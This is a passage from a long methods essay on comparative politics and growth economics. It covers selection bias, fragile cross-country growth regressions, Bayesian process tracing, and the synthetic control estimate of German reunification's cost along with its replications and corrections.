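According to Lijphart, Mill thought it "completely out of the question" to apply these methods to politics, because no two societies are similar enough. Lijphart finds that standard too strict and suggests four ways of getting closer to it. Researchers can add cases from other countries or earlier periods, merge variables that measure much the same thing, choose cases that are already alike in many respects, and focus on the variables with the most theoretical importance. Lijphart notes that adding cases makes it harder to keep them similar. One compromise is to compare a country with itself at another time, such as Germany under the Weimar and Bonn republics, although the country will have changed in other ways too.

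Lijphart also warns against dropping a hypothesis because of one contrary case, and admits he has done so himself. Giovanni Sartori linked political instability to systems with six or more significant parties, and Lijphart objected that the interwar Netherlands was stable with six parties. A single exception counts heavily against a claim that something always happens, but only slightly against a claim that it usually does.

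Countries also copy their neighbours, which anthropologists know as Galton's problem. If L adopted subsidies because K had, and then grew by selling parts to K's factories, the two countries are closer to one case than to two. Statisticians can express this as an effective number of cases. For *n* countries whose outcomes all have the same correlation ρ with one another, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

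Ten neighbouring countries whose outcomes have a pairwise correlation of 0.5 carry as much information about the average outcome as 1.8 independent countries. Adding more neighbours with the same correlation never raises that figure above two.

These limits come from the data, and an AI system that can examine more factors may make the problem worse. Suppose it searches 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no factors for one that explains why some of ten countries grew fast. Each factor has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten outcomes, so the system will find about one perfect match on average. A person who thinks of only eight factors will seldom find a perfect match by chance. The system therefore needs to report how many factors it tried, as well as the one that fitted.

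### Choosing cases by their success

People who want to know how countries grow rich tend to study countries that did. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, tested how this habit had affected the well-known claim that weak or repressed unions help a developing economy, for example by attracting foreign investors. Several scholars of Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico had argued this after noticing that all five governments kept tight control of labour during their fastest growth.

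Studying five successful countries can show what they had in common, but not whether countries that failed had it too. Geddes therefore collected growth rates from 1960 to 1982 for developing countries generally, leaving out communist countries, rich oil exporters, very small countries and those with long civil wars. Geddes then scored labour repression in each country from 1 to 4. A score of 1 meant that unions were free and strikes were legal and fairly common, as in India and Jamaica. A score of 4 meant that unions were illegal or wholly controlled, or that violence against workers was very severe, as in Syria and Benin.

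| Countries compared | Share of the variation in growth that repression accounts for |
|---|---|
| East Asia | 56% |
| Developing countries generally | 7%, with slightly slower growth where repression was greater |
| Those at least as advanced as South Korea | 1% |

A researcher can select countries by outcome without meaning to. A specialist who studies every country in East Asia has largely selected for high growth, because growth there averaged 5.2% a year, against 2.2% in Latin America and 1.0% in Africa.

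Geddes does not conclude that repression has no effect. The test compares only two variables, and a relationship might appear after adjusting for others. The scores are also rough. For countries where repression had changed radically, they usually describe the later regime, so some of the growth came before the repression that supposedly caused it. The test does show that the five success stories were not good evidence for the claim. In the published article, Geddes re-examined three influential studies in this way and reached a different conclusion each time.

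Selection can hide a real effect as well as suggest a false one. Suppose a policy adds 2 percentage points to growth, and luck adds 0, 2 or 4 points with equal probability. Across all countries, average growth is 4% with the policy and 2% without it. A researcher who studies only countries that grew by at least 4% will find averages of 5% with the policy and 4% without it, so the effect will appear to be half its true size. The only successes without the policy are the luckiest countries, and the researcher may construct elaborate explanations for them. Collier and Mahoney, in *Insights and Pitfalls* (1996), call a related problem "complexification based on extreme cases". They argue that selection bias should worry even qualitative researchers who do not care whether their findings generalise.

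A language model can make the same mistake of relying on successful cases, even when nobody chose them, if its training text contains far more about Singapore than about Benin. A user can check for this by asking the model which countries adopted the policy and did badly. If it cannot name any, such countries may be missing from its training text.

### Putting every country into one regression

Using all countries at once avoids hand-picking successes. From the early 1990s, economists did this with growth regressions, which estimate how growth varies with one factor while holding the other factors in the equation fixed. They found dozens of factors that seemed to matter, but they could not tell from theory which ones to include in the equation, and the results often changed with the choice.

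Levine and Renelt tested how badly in *A sensitivity analysis of cross-country growth regressions* (1992). Their equation had the form

growth = a + b<sub>y</sub>y + b<sub>z</sub>z + b<sub>x</sub>x + error,

where *z* is the factor under test, *y* is a fixed set of standard variables, such as initial income, and *x* is a set of up to three others from a long list. They ran the regression with every possible *x*. For each run they took the estimate of b<sub>z</sub> and went two standard errors below and above it. If the lowest of all these values was negative and the highest positive, they called the factor fragile. Almost every policy indicator was.

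In *I Just Ran Four Million Regressions*, Sala-i-Martin (1997) thought the test too harsh, since one odd regression among thousands is enough to fail a factor. He tested 59 factors in 30,856 regressions each, and 58 failed. Only the share of Confucians in the population passed, and because that share is close to zero outside East Asia, it mostly identifies the countries that had grown fastest. Even income in 1960 failed in a similar run, although its coefficient was statistically significant in all but 7 of 32,509 regressions.

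Sala-i-Martin's softer test averaged over the regressions, giving more weight to those that fitted better. A factor passed if at least 95% of the resulting distribution lay on one side of zero. In the working paper, 21 of the 59 factors passed. Eight of them describe a country's region, latitude or religion, which a government cannot choose as policy. Others, such as the rule of law and the number of years an economy had been open to trade, are closer to something a government could change. No measure of government spending passed.

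Easterly, in *National Policies and Economic Growth*, found that the link between policies and growth depended on countries with extreme policies and on the method of estimation. Research on state-owned banks shows how unstable such findings can be. La Porta and colleagues (2002), in *Government Ownership of Banks*, reported that countries with more state ownership in 1970 later grew more slowly, and took this as support for the view that politicians use such banks for their own ends. *Is Government Ownership of Banks Really Harmful to Growth?* found that state ownership was associated with faster growth between 1995 and 2007, and that the earlier result disappeared after adjusting for more fundamental causes of growth.

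### Why growth regressions can mislead about policy

Even a stable correlation would not have shown whether the policies work. Governments choose policies for a reason, and Dani Rodrik argued in *Why We Learn Nothing from Regressing Economic Growth on Policies* (2012) that this makes the standard growth regression uninformative about their effects. *The New Economics of Industrial Policy* (Juhász, Lane and Rodrik, 2024) sets out a version of the model behind his argument.

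It starts with an economy that has no policy:

g = (1 − θ)A.

Here *g* is growth and *A* is the growth the economy would have if its markets worked perfectly. The size of the market failure is θ, which is between 0 and 1. For instance, firms may invest too little in research because competitors copy the results.

The government can pay a subsidy *s*, also between 0 and 1, which corrects part of the failure. Paying it costs φα(s), an amount that rises faster and faster as the subsidy grows. A high φ means an incapable government, for which any given subsidy is more costly. Growth becomes

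g = (1 − θ(1 − s))A − φα(s).

A government that cares only about growth raises the subsidy until the gain from a small further increase, θA, equals the extra cost, φα′(s). Because that cost keeps rising, the government stops before *s* reaches 1, and part of the market failure remains.

Most governments also have political motives. The model gives them a benefit π(s) from subsidising their friends and a weight λ on growth, so that they maximise λg + π(s). They choose the subsidy at which

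λ[θA − φα′(s)] + π′(s) = 0.

An analyst observes *s* and *g* but not θ, φ or λ. The correlation between subsidies and growth depends on which of the three hidden quantities varies.

If only λ varies, governments that care less about growth pay larger subsidies than the economy needs, and growth suffers. Subsidies and growth are negatively correlated. Now suppose instead that every government cares only about growth and that only θ varies. Governments with larger market failures pay larger subsidies, but since they never correct the whole failure, their economies still grow more slowly. The correlation is negative again, although every subsidy helps. In the same way, patients who get the most treatment in hospital often have the worst outcomes, because they were the sickest. If only φ varies, the correlation is positive, since more capable governments pay larger subsidies and get more growth.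 (Juhász and colleagues' wording has this the wrong way round, but their derivatives imply it.)

A numerical example shows how complete the ambiguity can be. Suppose *A* is 5%, α(s) is s²/2, and an analyst has data on two countries, V and W.

| | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Growth | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| Growth without the subsidy, if both governments care only about growth | 4.0% | 2.0% |
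| Growth without the subsidy, if both favour their friends | 4.12% | 4.12% |

The third row follows if φ is 5 and the market failures are 0.2 and 0.6. The last row follows if φ is 9.71, both market failures are 0.176, and W's government cares less about growth than V's does. In both worlds, a regression would show growth falling by 0.3 points for every extra 0.1 of subsidy. But W's subsidy adds 0.9 points to growth in the first world and subtracts 1.2 in the second.

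Early studies of industrial policy found that industries with more subsidies or protection generally performed worse, even in Japan and South Korea. Economists concluded that the policies had failed, but the data were equally consistent with the policies having succeeded.

Rodrik's title is slightly too strong, because a regression becomes informative if we have other evidence about why governments acted. It also helps to find subsidies that were assigned by some outside event, though Juhász and colleagues warn that this measures the effect of subsidies scattered at random. Critics and supporters can still disagree about whether real governments choose worse or better than chance.

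### Evidence from inside one country

To tell the two worlds apart, a researcher could examine how W's government chose its subsidies and what the firms did with the money. *Process tracing* means searching a single case for evidence of the steps by which a cause would have led to an outcome. That evidence can include minutes, letters and the order of events. Defenders of the method answer the small-n problem by arguing that one country can supply many pieces of evidence. An issue of the Comparative Politics Newsletter (1998) noted that scholars often return to a few cases to check their measures and refine their causal conclusions. Its example was research on why democracies seldom fight one another, where case studies followed a first phase of statistical work. Lijphart had recommended the reverse order, in which researchers use a few cases to form hypotheses and then test them statistically.

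Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) classifies evidence by how likely it is to be found if a claim is true and how likely if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a subsidy caused W's largest steelmaker to build an export plant it would not otherwise have built. A *hoop test* checks for evidence that should almost certainly exist if the claim is true, such as proof that the directors knew of the subsidy before they decided. Finding this evidence proves little, but its absence weakens the claim considerably. A *smoking gun* is evidence that would rarely exist if the claim were false, such as a board minute stating that the firm will drop the plant unless it gets the subsidy. A *straw in the wind* is weak evidence whether or not it is found, while a *doubly decisive* test gives strong evidence in both cases.

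Bayes' rule turns these tests into arithmetic. Suppose that before the search the analyst gives the claim a probability of 0.40, and that the board minute would turn up with probability 0.30 if the claim is true and 0.03 if it is false. If the analyst finds it, the probability of the claim becomes

(0.40 × 0.30) / (0.40 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.03) = 0.12 / 0.138 = 0.87.

If the minute does not turn up, the probability becomes

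(0.40 × 0.70) / (0.40 × 0.70 + 0.60 × 0.97) = 0.28 / 0.862 = 0.32.

The table gives invented probabilities for all four tests, starting from 0.40 each time.

| Test | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | If false | Belief if found | Belief if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Smoking gun | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Doubly decisive | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
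| Straw in the wind | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.35 |

A single good document can be stronger evidence than several extra countries. The three-country table at the start is weak evidence by comparison. Its pattern has a probability of 0.34 if subsidies raise the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.125 if every country has an even chance with or without them. Seeing the table should raise the probability that subsidies help from 0.40 to 0.65, before accounting for market access.

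### Where the likelihoods come from

The figure of 0.87 depends on the 0.03, which nobody has measured. A firm lobbying for money has a strong reason to record in its minutes that it cannot build without help. If firms that would have built anyway write such minutes 15% of the time, finding them raises the probability from 0.40 to only 0.57. If they write them as often as firms that really need the money, the probability stays at 0.40.

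Tasha Fairfield and Andrew Charman, in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing* (2017), give step-by-step rules for this kind of reasoning. They warn that researchers cannot specify the probabilities unambiguously. They value the method partly because it helps researchers locate their disagreements. In the steel example, two historians could discover that they disagree only about how often firms bluff. Macartan Humphreys and Alan Jacobs, in *Mixing Methods* (2015), combine documents from within cases with comparisons across cases in one Bayesian model, so that each kind of evidence can correct assumptions about the other. Researchers still have to start with beliefs about how informative each kind of document is.

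An AI system that could read every archive could count how often firms that were refused a subsidy made the same threat and then built anyway, which would replace a guess about bluffing with a frequency. A thorough search would also make the absence of a document stronger evidence. If a search would find the minute 90% of the time when the claim is true, failing to find it lowers the claim's probability to 0.06 instead of 0.32.

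The same capacity also makes it easy to find support for false claims. Suppose the system searches the records of 50 firms for evidence that subsidies generally caused them to build. If the claim is false and each archive has a 3% chance of containing a misleading minute, the chance of finding at least one is 78%. Finding one minute is then almost no evidence for the claim, whereas finding 15 would be very strong evidence, since the expected number is 15 if the claim is true and between one and two if it is false. The system therefore has to report how many archives it searched and how many contained a minute. It also has to check for copies. Two independent minutes would raise the probability from 0.40 to 0.99, but if one clerk copied the other's wording, the second minute adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.87, the same as after one minute.

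Some of the evidence historians want was never written down, as when ministers settle things by telephone, or was later destroyed, as when firms shred files. Better AI can read the surviving documents faster and more completely, but it cannot recover a conversation that nobody recorded.

### Explaining one case and predicting the next

Even a decisive minute is evidence about only one plant. To show that the subsidy raised W's growth, a historian would also have to show that the plant increased exports and that those exports increased growth, instead of drawing workers and capital away from other firms. If each of the three links has a probability of 0.87 and they are independent, the probability that all three hold is 0.66.

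Suppose the historian establishes all of it. We then know what would have happened in W without the subsidy, which belongs to Pearl's layer of imagining. A government elsewhere wants to know what would happen if it adopted the policy now. One success shows that the policy can work, but not how often it does. If W had been drawn at random, and every success rate from 0 to 1 had seemed equally likely beforehand, one success would put the chance of success in the next country at two in three. But historians seldom draw countries at random. If they chose W because the policy was known to have worked there, they would have found a success even if the policy works in only one country in a hundred.

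Knowledge of the conditions under which a policy worked can be useful in other countries. If W's records show that the subsidy worked because officials cut off firms that missed their export targets, an adviser can ask whether officials in the next country could do the same. One case cannot show that this condition was necessary, but researchers can check for it in countries where subsidies failed.

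## Building a comparison for one country: synthetic control

No other country is similar enough to W to show how fast W would have grown without its subsidy, but an average of several countries may come closer. A *synthetic control* is a weighted average of places without the policy, with the weights chosen so that the average matches the place with the policy before the policy began. Alberto Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced the method in 2003 to estimate what terrorism had cost the Basque Country. *Using Synthetic Controls* (Abadie 2021) lists later applications to tobacco control, minimum wages, immigration and organised crime. The ten-year estimate for right-to-carry laws also came from this method.

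The best-known example is the reunification of East and West Germany in October 1990, when income per person was about three times as high in the West. In *Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method* (2011, revised 2015), Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller studied the economic cost to West Germans. They compared GDP per person in the territory of the former West Germany up to 2003 with an estimate of what it would have been if the two German states had stayed separate.

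### Choosing countries, predictors and weights

The researcher builds the synthetic control from a *donor pool*, a set of places without the policy. Donors should respond to the same economic forces as the country under study and should not have had large shocks of their own. Abadie and colleagues started with the 24 countries that belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, in 1990. They left out Luxembourg and Iceland because they were small and peculiar, Turkey because it was much poorer, Ireland because of its boom in the 1990s, and Finland and Sweden because of their financial crises. Without these six and West Germany itself, 17 donors remain, but the published study also omits Canada, which leaves 16.

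The next step is to choose *predictors*, characteristics from before the policy that help forecast the outcome. The German study used six: income per person, openness to trade, inflation, industry's share of the economy, schooling and investment.

A program then searches for the weights. Let West Germany be country 1, with the value X<sub>1m</sub> on predictor *m*. Donor *j* has the value X<sub>jm</sub> and gets the weight w<sub>j</sub>. The program minimises

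Σ<sub>m</sub> v<sub>m</sub> (X<sub>1m</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>X<sub>jm</sub>)²,

while keeping every w<sub>j</sub> at zero or above and making them sum to one. The expression in brackets is the mismatch on one predictor, and v<sub>m</sub> determines how much that mismatch counts.

Suppose a country has an income of 16 and an investment rate of 27. Donor A has 15 and 24, and donor B has 19 and 28. Matching income alone requires a weight of 0.25 on B, and matching investment alone requires 0.75. If both predictors count equally, B gets 0.50. If income gets 90% of the importance, B gets 0.30. Researchers usually choose the importance of each predictor, the *v*'s, so that the weighted average of the donors tracks the country's outcome as closely as possible in the years before the policy.

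The limits on the weights prevent extrapolation. If the country's income were 23, weights of −1 on A and 2 on B would match it exactly (2 × 19 − 15 = 23), even though both donors are poorer. Abadie and colleagues show that an ordinary regression also compares a country with a weighted sum of the others, but the weights can be negative and the regression doesn't display them. In the German data, a regression puts negative weights on Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain. A synthetic control cannot use negative weights, so when a country lies outside the range of its donors, the mismatch is visible.

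The published synthetic West Germany is 42% Austria, 22% United States, 16% Japan, 11% Switzerland and 9% Netherlands. The other 11 donors get no weight. The table compares synthetic West Germany with the real country and with the average of all 16 donors, using the corrected averages from *Erratum* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025).

| Before reunification | Average of donors | West Germany | Synthetic West Germany |
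|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per person (dollars) | 15,038 | 15,809 | 15,802 |
| Schooling | 44.4 | 55.5 | 55.2 |
| Trade openness | 35.3 | 56.8 | 56.9 |
| Investment rate (%) | 25.7 | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Industry share (%) | 34.2 | 34.5 | 34.4 |
| Inflation (%) | 5.7 | 2.6 | 3.5 |

Only inflation matches poorly. West Germany had the lowest inflation in the sample, and no average of countries with higher inflation can equal it.

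The last step is to follow both series after the policy begins. The estimated effect in year *t* is

τ<sub>t</sub> = Y<sub>1t</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>Y<sub>jt</sub>,

the country's actual outcome minus the weighted average of the donors' outcomes, with the weights unchanged. Di Stefano and Mellace (2026), in *The inclusive synthetic control method*, reproduced the published estimates.

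| Year | Gap in GDP per person |
|---|---|
| 1990 | +$8 |
| 1995 | −$1,217 |
| 2000 | −$2,645 |
| 2003 | −$3,372 |
| Average, 1990–2003 | −$1,570 |

The average loss is about 7.7% of West Germany's 1990 income. There is almost no loss in the early years, which fits the view of economists at the time that reunification had set off a boom in demand. The gap opens from 1992 and keeps widening.

### Why a long match counts as evidence

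The gap measures the effect of reunification only if synthetic West Germany would have kept tracking the real one. The usual argument that it would have done so relies on a *factor model*, which explains why countries' incomes move together. In its simplest form, income without the policy is

Y<sub>jt</sub> = δ<sub>t</sub> + λ<sub>t</sub>μ<sub>j</sub> + ε<sub>jt</sub>.

Here δ<sub>t</sub> affects every country equally, λ<sub>t</sub> is a common shock such as a jump in the oil price, μ<sub>j</sub> is country *j*'s exposure to that shock, and ε<sub>jt</sub> is the country's own luck that year. Nobody observes the exposures. Substituting this into the formula for the gap gives

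gap = policy effect + λ<sub>t</sub>(μ<sub>1</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>μ<sub>j</sub>) + (ε<sub>1t</sub> − Σ<sub>j</sub> w<sub>j</sub>ε<sub>jt</sub>).

The common term δ<sub>t</sub> cancels because the weights sum to one. The middle term disappears if the synthetic control has the same exposure as the real country. Abadie and colleagues argue that two economies are unlikely to follow the same path for decades, through many different shocks, unless their exposures are alike. Matching over a long period therefore helps control for unmeasured confounders.

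A synthetic control matched over only a few years before the policy may have fitted only luck. Suppose each country's outcome is its exposure times a common shock, plus any luck. Donor P has an exposure of 1, donor Q has 3, and the country under study has 2, so the right weights are half and half. The shock is 1 in every year before the policy. If the match uses a single such year, and luck adds 0.5 to the country's outcome that year, the outcome is 2.5. Putting a weight of 0.75 on Q matches this perfectly but gives the synthetic control an exposure of 2.5. If the shock later rises to 4, the country would reach 8 without the policy, but the synthetic control predicts 10. A policy that does nothing would then appear to lower the outcome by 2.

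With 25 years of data, luck that is typically 0.5 in one year averages out to about 0.1, and the typical false effect shrinks from 2 to 0.4. The synthetic control fits the years before the policy slightly less closely, because it no longer matches each year's luck, but it forecasts better. Overfitting is most likely when there are many donors and few years, because some combination of the donors will then match almost any path.

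One way to detect overfitting is to pretend that the policy began earlier. Abadie and colleagues moved reunification to 1970 and to 1980, fitted the weights on the years before each false date, and found no noticeable gap in the years that followed. This is good evidence against overfitting, though it covers only the kinds of shock that occurred before 1990.

New kinds of shock are a harder problem. If λ<sub>t</sub> for some shock was zero in every year before the policy, even a perfect thirty-year match gives no information about countries' exposure to it. Finland, for example, sold much of its exports to the Soviet Union. While that trade was steady, Finland's income could move in parallel with the incomes of countries that sold little there. The Soviet collapse in 1991 then hurt Finland far more than those countries. An analyst could have seen the danger in Finland's trade records, but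 not in its past income with any fitting method. An AI system that builds a synthetic control should therefore also look for new shocks after the policy date and find out which donors they hit.

### Ranking West Germany among its donors

In a *placebo test*, the researcher runs the same analysis where no effect should exist, to see how large an effect appears anyway. Here the researcher pretends that each donor in turn had reunified in 1990 and builds a synthetic control for it from the other countries.

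The raw gaps are not comparable, because some countries match badly from the start. Switzerland was the richest country in the sample for most of the period before 1990, so no average of the others could reach its income. In the 2011 draft, its synthetic version was simply the United States. Portugal, the poorest, had the opposite problem. Abadie and colleagues therefore divide the typical gap after 1990 by the typical gap before it. For country *j* with gaps g<sub>jt</sub>, the ratio is

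r<sub>j</sub> = √(average of g<sub>jt</sub>² after 1990) / √(average of g<sub>jt</sub>² before 1990).

West Germany's ratio was about 15, the highest of the 17 countries. The *p-value* is the share of countries, including West Germany, whose ratio is at least that high, so it is 1/17, or 0.059.

No result could have given a lower p-value. With *J* donors, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(J + 1), so a study with 16 donors can never reach the conventional threshold of 0.05, even if the policy halved the country's income. A study needs at least 19 donors to reach it. Using all 23 other OECD members of 1990 would have lowered the minimum to 1/24, or 0.042, but would have included countries that the researchers had good reasons to leave out. A more capable analyst would face the same limit, because it depends only on the number of suitable countries.

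The p-value also means less than it would in a randomized trial. It gives the chance that West Germany would rank first if the reunifying country had been chosen at random, but it wasn't. The p-value is best read as a measure of how unusual West Germany's path was among rich countries in those years. The ratio ignores direction, so a country that did unexpectedly well counts against the German result as much as one that did badly.

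### What happened when others repeated the study

Klößner, Kaul and colleagues (2018), in *Comparative politics and the synthetic control method revisited*, tried to reproduce the country weights with different software and got different ones. They got a third set when they listed the countries in a different order. They traced the problem to how the published study had chosen *v*, the importance of each predictor. Abadie and colleagues had used predictors from the 1970s to forecast income in the 1980s, kept the values of *v* that forecast best, and applied them to predictors from the 1980s to get the final country weights.

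Many *v*'s forecast equally well. Income could get anywhere from 38.5% to 87.7% of the importance with exactly the same forecasting error. These choices of *v* give the same country weights for the 1970s but different ones for the 1980s, so the final weights depend on which solution the software finds first. As a rule of thumb, Klößner and colleagues expect this ambiguity when there are more predictors than donors with positive weights in the first step. The German study had six predictors and five such donors.

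The choice of weights hardly affected the main result. Austria's weight could vary between 41.6% and 47.1%, and the Netherlands' between 0.6% and 9.4%, but the resulting estimates of West German income differed by only $73 on average. *Synthetic Control with Prediction Intervals*, a teaching example, also gets a similar result with different weights. It puts 19% of the weight on Italy, which has none in the published version, and finds an average loss of $1,668 for 1991–2003, compared with $1,691 in the published estimates.

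Removing the United States from the donor pool made more difference. Klößner and colleagues did this after switching to the standard method, which fits everything in one step and so avoids the ambiguity.

| | All 16 donors | Without the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated loss in 2003 | about 11% | about 8% |
| West Germany's ratio | 14.9 | 8.2 |

The loss is still substantial, but West Germany no longer ranks first, because Norway's ratio of 12.7 is higher. The p-value is then at least 2/16, or 0.125. The original study reported that its finding held when any one donor was left out. The check that left out the United States relied on one of many equally good solutions, and all the others gave a smaller loss.

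This is not enough reason to drop the United States, which was one of the few countries as rich as West Germany. Removing it makes the match worse, which by itself lowers the ratio. But the United States also had an unusually strong 1990s, so the estimate partly depends on whether West Germany would have shared in that boom. A historian of the German economy may be more help with that question than a better algorithm. Norway's high ratio is probably due to the rapid growth of its oil output in the same years, but it still counts against the German result in the ranking.

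Francis (2025), in *A Replication of "Comparative Politics and the Synthetic Control Method"*, raised three objections. One is that Abadie and colleagues removed countries that did badly in the 1990s, which could make the counterfactual too high and the estimated loss too large. Finland and Sweden did do badly, but Ireland, also excluded, did very well. Abadie and colleagues had reported in the draft that these three countries get zero weight when included, so leaving them out did not change the estimated loss. It may still have changed West Germany's rank among the placebo gaps, because a country with zero weight in synthetic West Germany still gets a placebo gap of its own, and the Finnish and Swedish crises could have produced large ones.

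The second objection is that the income series was in each year's dollars, although the study had stated that it was in constant 2002 dollars. Francis found that with incomes adjusted for inflation, West Germany's result stayed significant at the 0.10 level but did less well in other checks.

The third concerns how statisticians construct real incomes. They compare price levels across countries in one reference year and then extend each series using the country's own growth. Changing the reference year changes the countries' relative incomes in every year. Francis repeated the study with each year from 1960 to 2003 as the reference, and only 8 of the 44 versions gave a p-value below 0.10. With 16 donors, ranking second gives a p-value of 2/17, or 0.118, so a p-value below 0.10 requires ranking first. If all the versions used the same donors, West Germany lost first place in the other 36.

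In their erratum, Abadie and colleagues thank Francis for pointing out the wrong label and confirm that the figures are in current dollars. They say that no harmonised real series covers West Germany and all the donors over these years. Dividing both series by the same price index changes the dollar amounts but not the percentage loss in any year. It does change the headline figure of 7.7%, because that figure compares later dollars with 1990 income. The gap of $3,372 in 2003 is about a sixth of 1990 income but only about a tenth of synthetic West Germany's income in 2003.

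The *Supplementary Appendix to Erratum* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2025) also removes inflation before fitting the weights. Among the main weights, only Japan's changes, from 0.16 to 0.15, and West Germany still ranks first, but its ratio falls from about 15 to about 4. A $100 error in 1960 becomes more than $300 in 1990 dollars, so removing inflation enlarges the errors before reunification and shrinks the gaps after it. Rising prices therefore produced much of the original ratio. The new calculation uses one American price index for every country, so it corrects the labelling problem but doesn't answer the objection about reference years.

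Every version described so far shows West Germany falling behind, in most cases by about a tenth by 2003. Its first place in the ranking is much less certain. An AI system that has read only the 2015 article will probably be too confident about the ranking and give the wrong unit for the loss. Even Di Stefano and Mellace, who wrote more than a year after the correction, describe the figures as 2002 dollars.

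### When the policy affects the donors

Donor countries are meant to show what would have happened without the policy, but the policy can affect them too. Austria, which makes up 42% of synthetic West Germany, borders Germany and trades heavily with it. If reunification diverted German demand and investment from Austria to eastern Germany and lowered Austrian GDP per person by $1,000, the figure for synthetic West Germany would fall by $420, and the estimated loss from reunification would be $420 too small.

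Dropping Austria avoids this but damages the match. Di Stefano and Mellace found that the typical error before 1990 rises from $119 to $261, and that the estimated loss rises from $1,570 a year to $2,387. They prefer to keep Austria and correct for the spillover. To do so, they also build a synthetic Austria, which is 33% West Germany. With θ for the true effect on West Germany and γ for the true effect on Austria, each estimated gap equals the true effect minus whatever leaks in through the other country:

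estimated gap for West Germany = θ − 0.42γ  
estimated gap for Austria = γ − 0.33θ.

The average gap is −$1,570 for West Germany and +$304 for Austria. A third of synthetic Austria is West Germany, which had itself fallen behind, so Austria would look good by comparison even if reunification had not affected it. Its positive gap therefore doesn't show that reunification made Austrians richer. Solving the two equations gives a loss of $1,677 for West Germans and $254 for Austrians, slightly different from what the rounded weights give.

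The correction depends on a good synthetic Austria. If West Germany is left out of it, Austria appears to have gained $418, and the loss for West Germans comes to $1,394.

| Version | Average loss per West German per year, 1990–2003 |
|---|---|
| 2011 draft, with Canada | about $1,400 |
| Published study | $1,570 |
| Without Austria | $2,387 |
| Corrected for the effect on Austria | $1,677 |
| Same, with no West Germany in synthetic Austria | $1,394 |

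Di Stefano and Mellace have a reason to prefer $1,677, since the synthetic Austria without West Germany forecasts much worse when they hold back the 1980s to test it. But the estimated effect on Austria changes sign depending on whether West Germany is included. Their method also requires the analyst to decide in advance which donors the policy could have affected. They treat the United States and Japan as unaffected, and together those two countries make up 38% of synthetic West Germany.

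### Poor matches and selective reporting

If a country is outside the range of its donors, it differs from its synthetic control even before the policy. *Honest Inference for Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Fit* (Spruk, 2026) builds on work by Ferman and Pinto, who showed that more years of data may not fix this. If unmeasured exposures also influence which country adopts the policy, the estimate stays biased however long the record is.

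Spruk simulated many policies with known effects and found that standard 95% ranges contained the true effect only 82% of the time, even when the treated country's growth came from the same distribution as the donors'. The ranges are too narrow because the method uses the same years to fit the weights and to estimate the size of the errors, and a model's errors look smallest in the years it was fitted to.

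The remedy is to fit the weights on the earlier pre-policy years and check the gap in the later pre-policy years. Suppose the gap widens by $50 a year in those later years. If that drift continued in a straight line, the gap would reach −$500 ten years after the policy began, even if the policy did nothing. If the actual gap is −$1,300, only the other $800 can count as an effect. But the drift might have bent. If its slope could change by up to *c* dollars each year, the projected gap could be off by up to 55*c* after ten years (the sum of 1 to 10, times *c*). The sign of the effect is therefore in doubt once *c* exceeds about $14.50. Spruk calls this threshold the *breakdown curvature* and compares it with how much the donors' placebo paths bend.

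The German result holds up better under this test than other famous ones. It withstands more bending than any donor's path shows, though it withstands less if the method leaves out 1990 when estimating the drift. The estimated cost of terrorism in the Basque Country withstands as much bending as most placebos show. The estimate for California's 1988 tobacco programme, a standard textbook example, holds only if we assume less bending than most placebos show.

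An analyst who tries many versions of a synthetic control can pick the most impressive one. Ferman, Pinto and Possebom showed that the freedom to choose predictors makes this possible. With 16 donors, the country has a 1 in 17 chance of ranking first even if the policy does nothing. If an analyst tries five versions and their results are independent, the chance that the country ranks first in at least one is 26%. Real versions overlap, so the true chance for five is lower, but an analyst can try many more. Six predictors form 63 possible sets, and using either all the donors or all but one gives 17 pools, which makes 1,071 combinations. An AI agent could run all of them in an afternoon, and it should report the whole distribution of estimates and how often the country ranks first.

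### Cuba and the problem of simultaneous changes

Even with a perfect counterfactual, the gap between a country and its counterfactual measures the combined effect of everything that happened to that country and not to its donors. After reunification, West Germany made large payments to the East, converted East German savings into its own currency, and took in migrants. The gap is the right measure of what reunification cost, because all of these were part of it, but a government can't use it to work out what the currency conversion alone cost.

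Cuba in 1961 is a harder example. After the 1959 revolution, the new government took over farms and most large companies, and in 1961 it nationalised private schools and ran a national literacy campaign. In the same few years, the United States stopped buying Cuban sugar and imposed an embargo, exiles backed by the CIA invaded, many doctors and engineers emigrated, and the Soviet Union began to buy the sugar and send aid. Suppose that a synthetic Cuba, built from other Latin American countries, ends up with an income 30% higher than the real one's. The table gives two invented accounts of that gap.

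| Contribution to the gap (percentage points) | Account 1 | Account 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalisation and planning | −30 | −5 |
| American embargo | −10 | −30 |
| Emigration of professionals | −10 | −15 |
| Soviet support | +20 | +20 |
| Total | −30 | −30 |

In the first account the reforms were a disaster, and in the second they did modest harm. Both accounts fit the data perfectly, for the same reason that worlds A and B did in the table of 200 countries. Even a very close match before 1961 wouldn't solve this problem, and a high rank among the placebos would show only that something unusual happened to Cuba. The analyst would also need to fit the weights only on data from before 1959. If the policy is dated to 1961 and the data run up to 1960, the synthetic control will partly match an economy that the revolution had already changed.

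Cuba's revolution may also have affected the donor countries used for comparison. In 1961 the United States launched the Alliance for Progress, an aid programme for Latin America intended partly to keep other countries from following Cuba's example. If the programme made the comparison countries richer, the gap overstates Cuba's loss.

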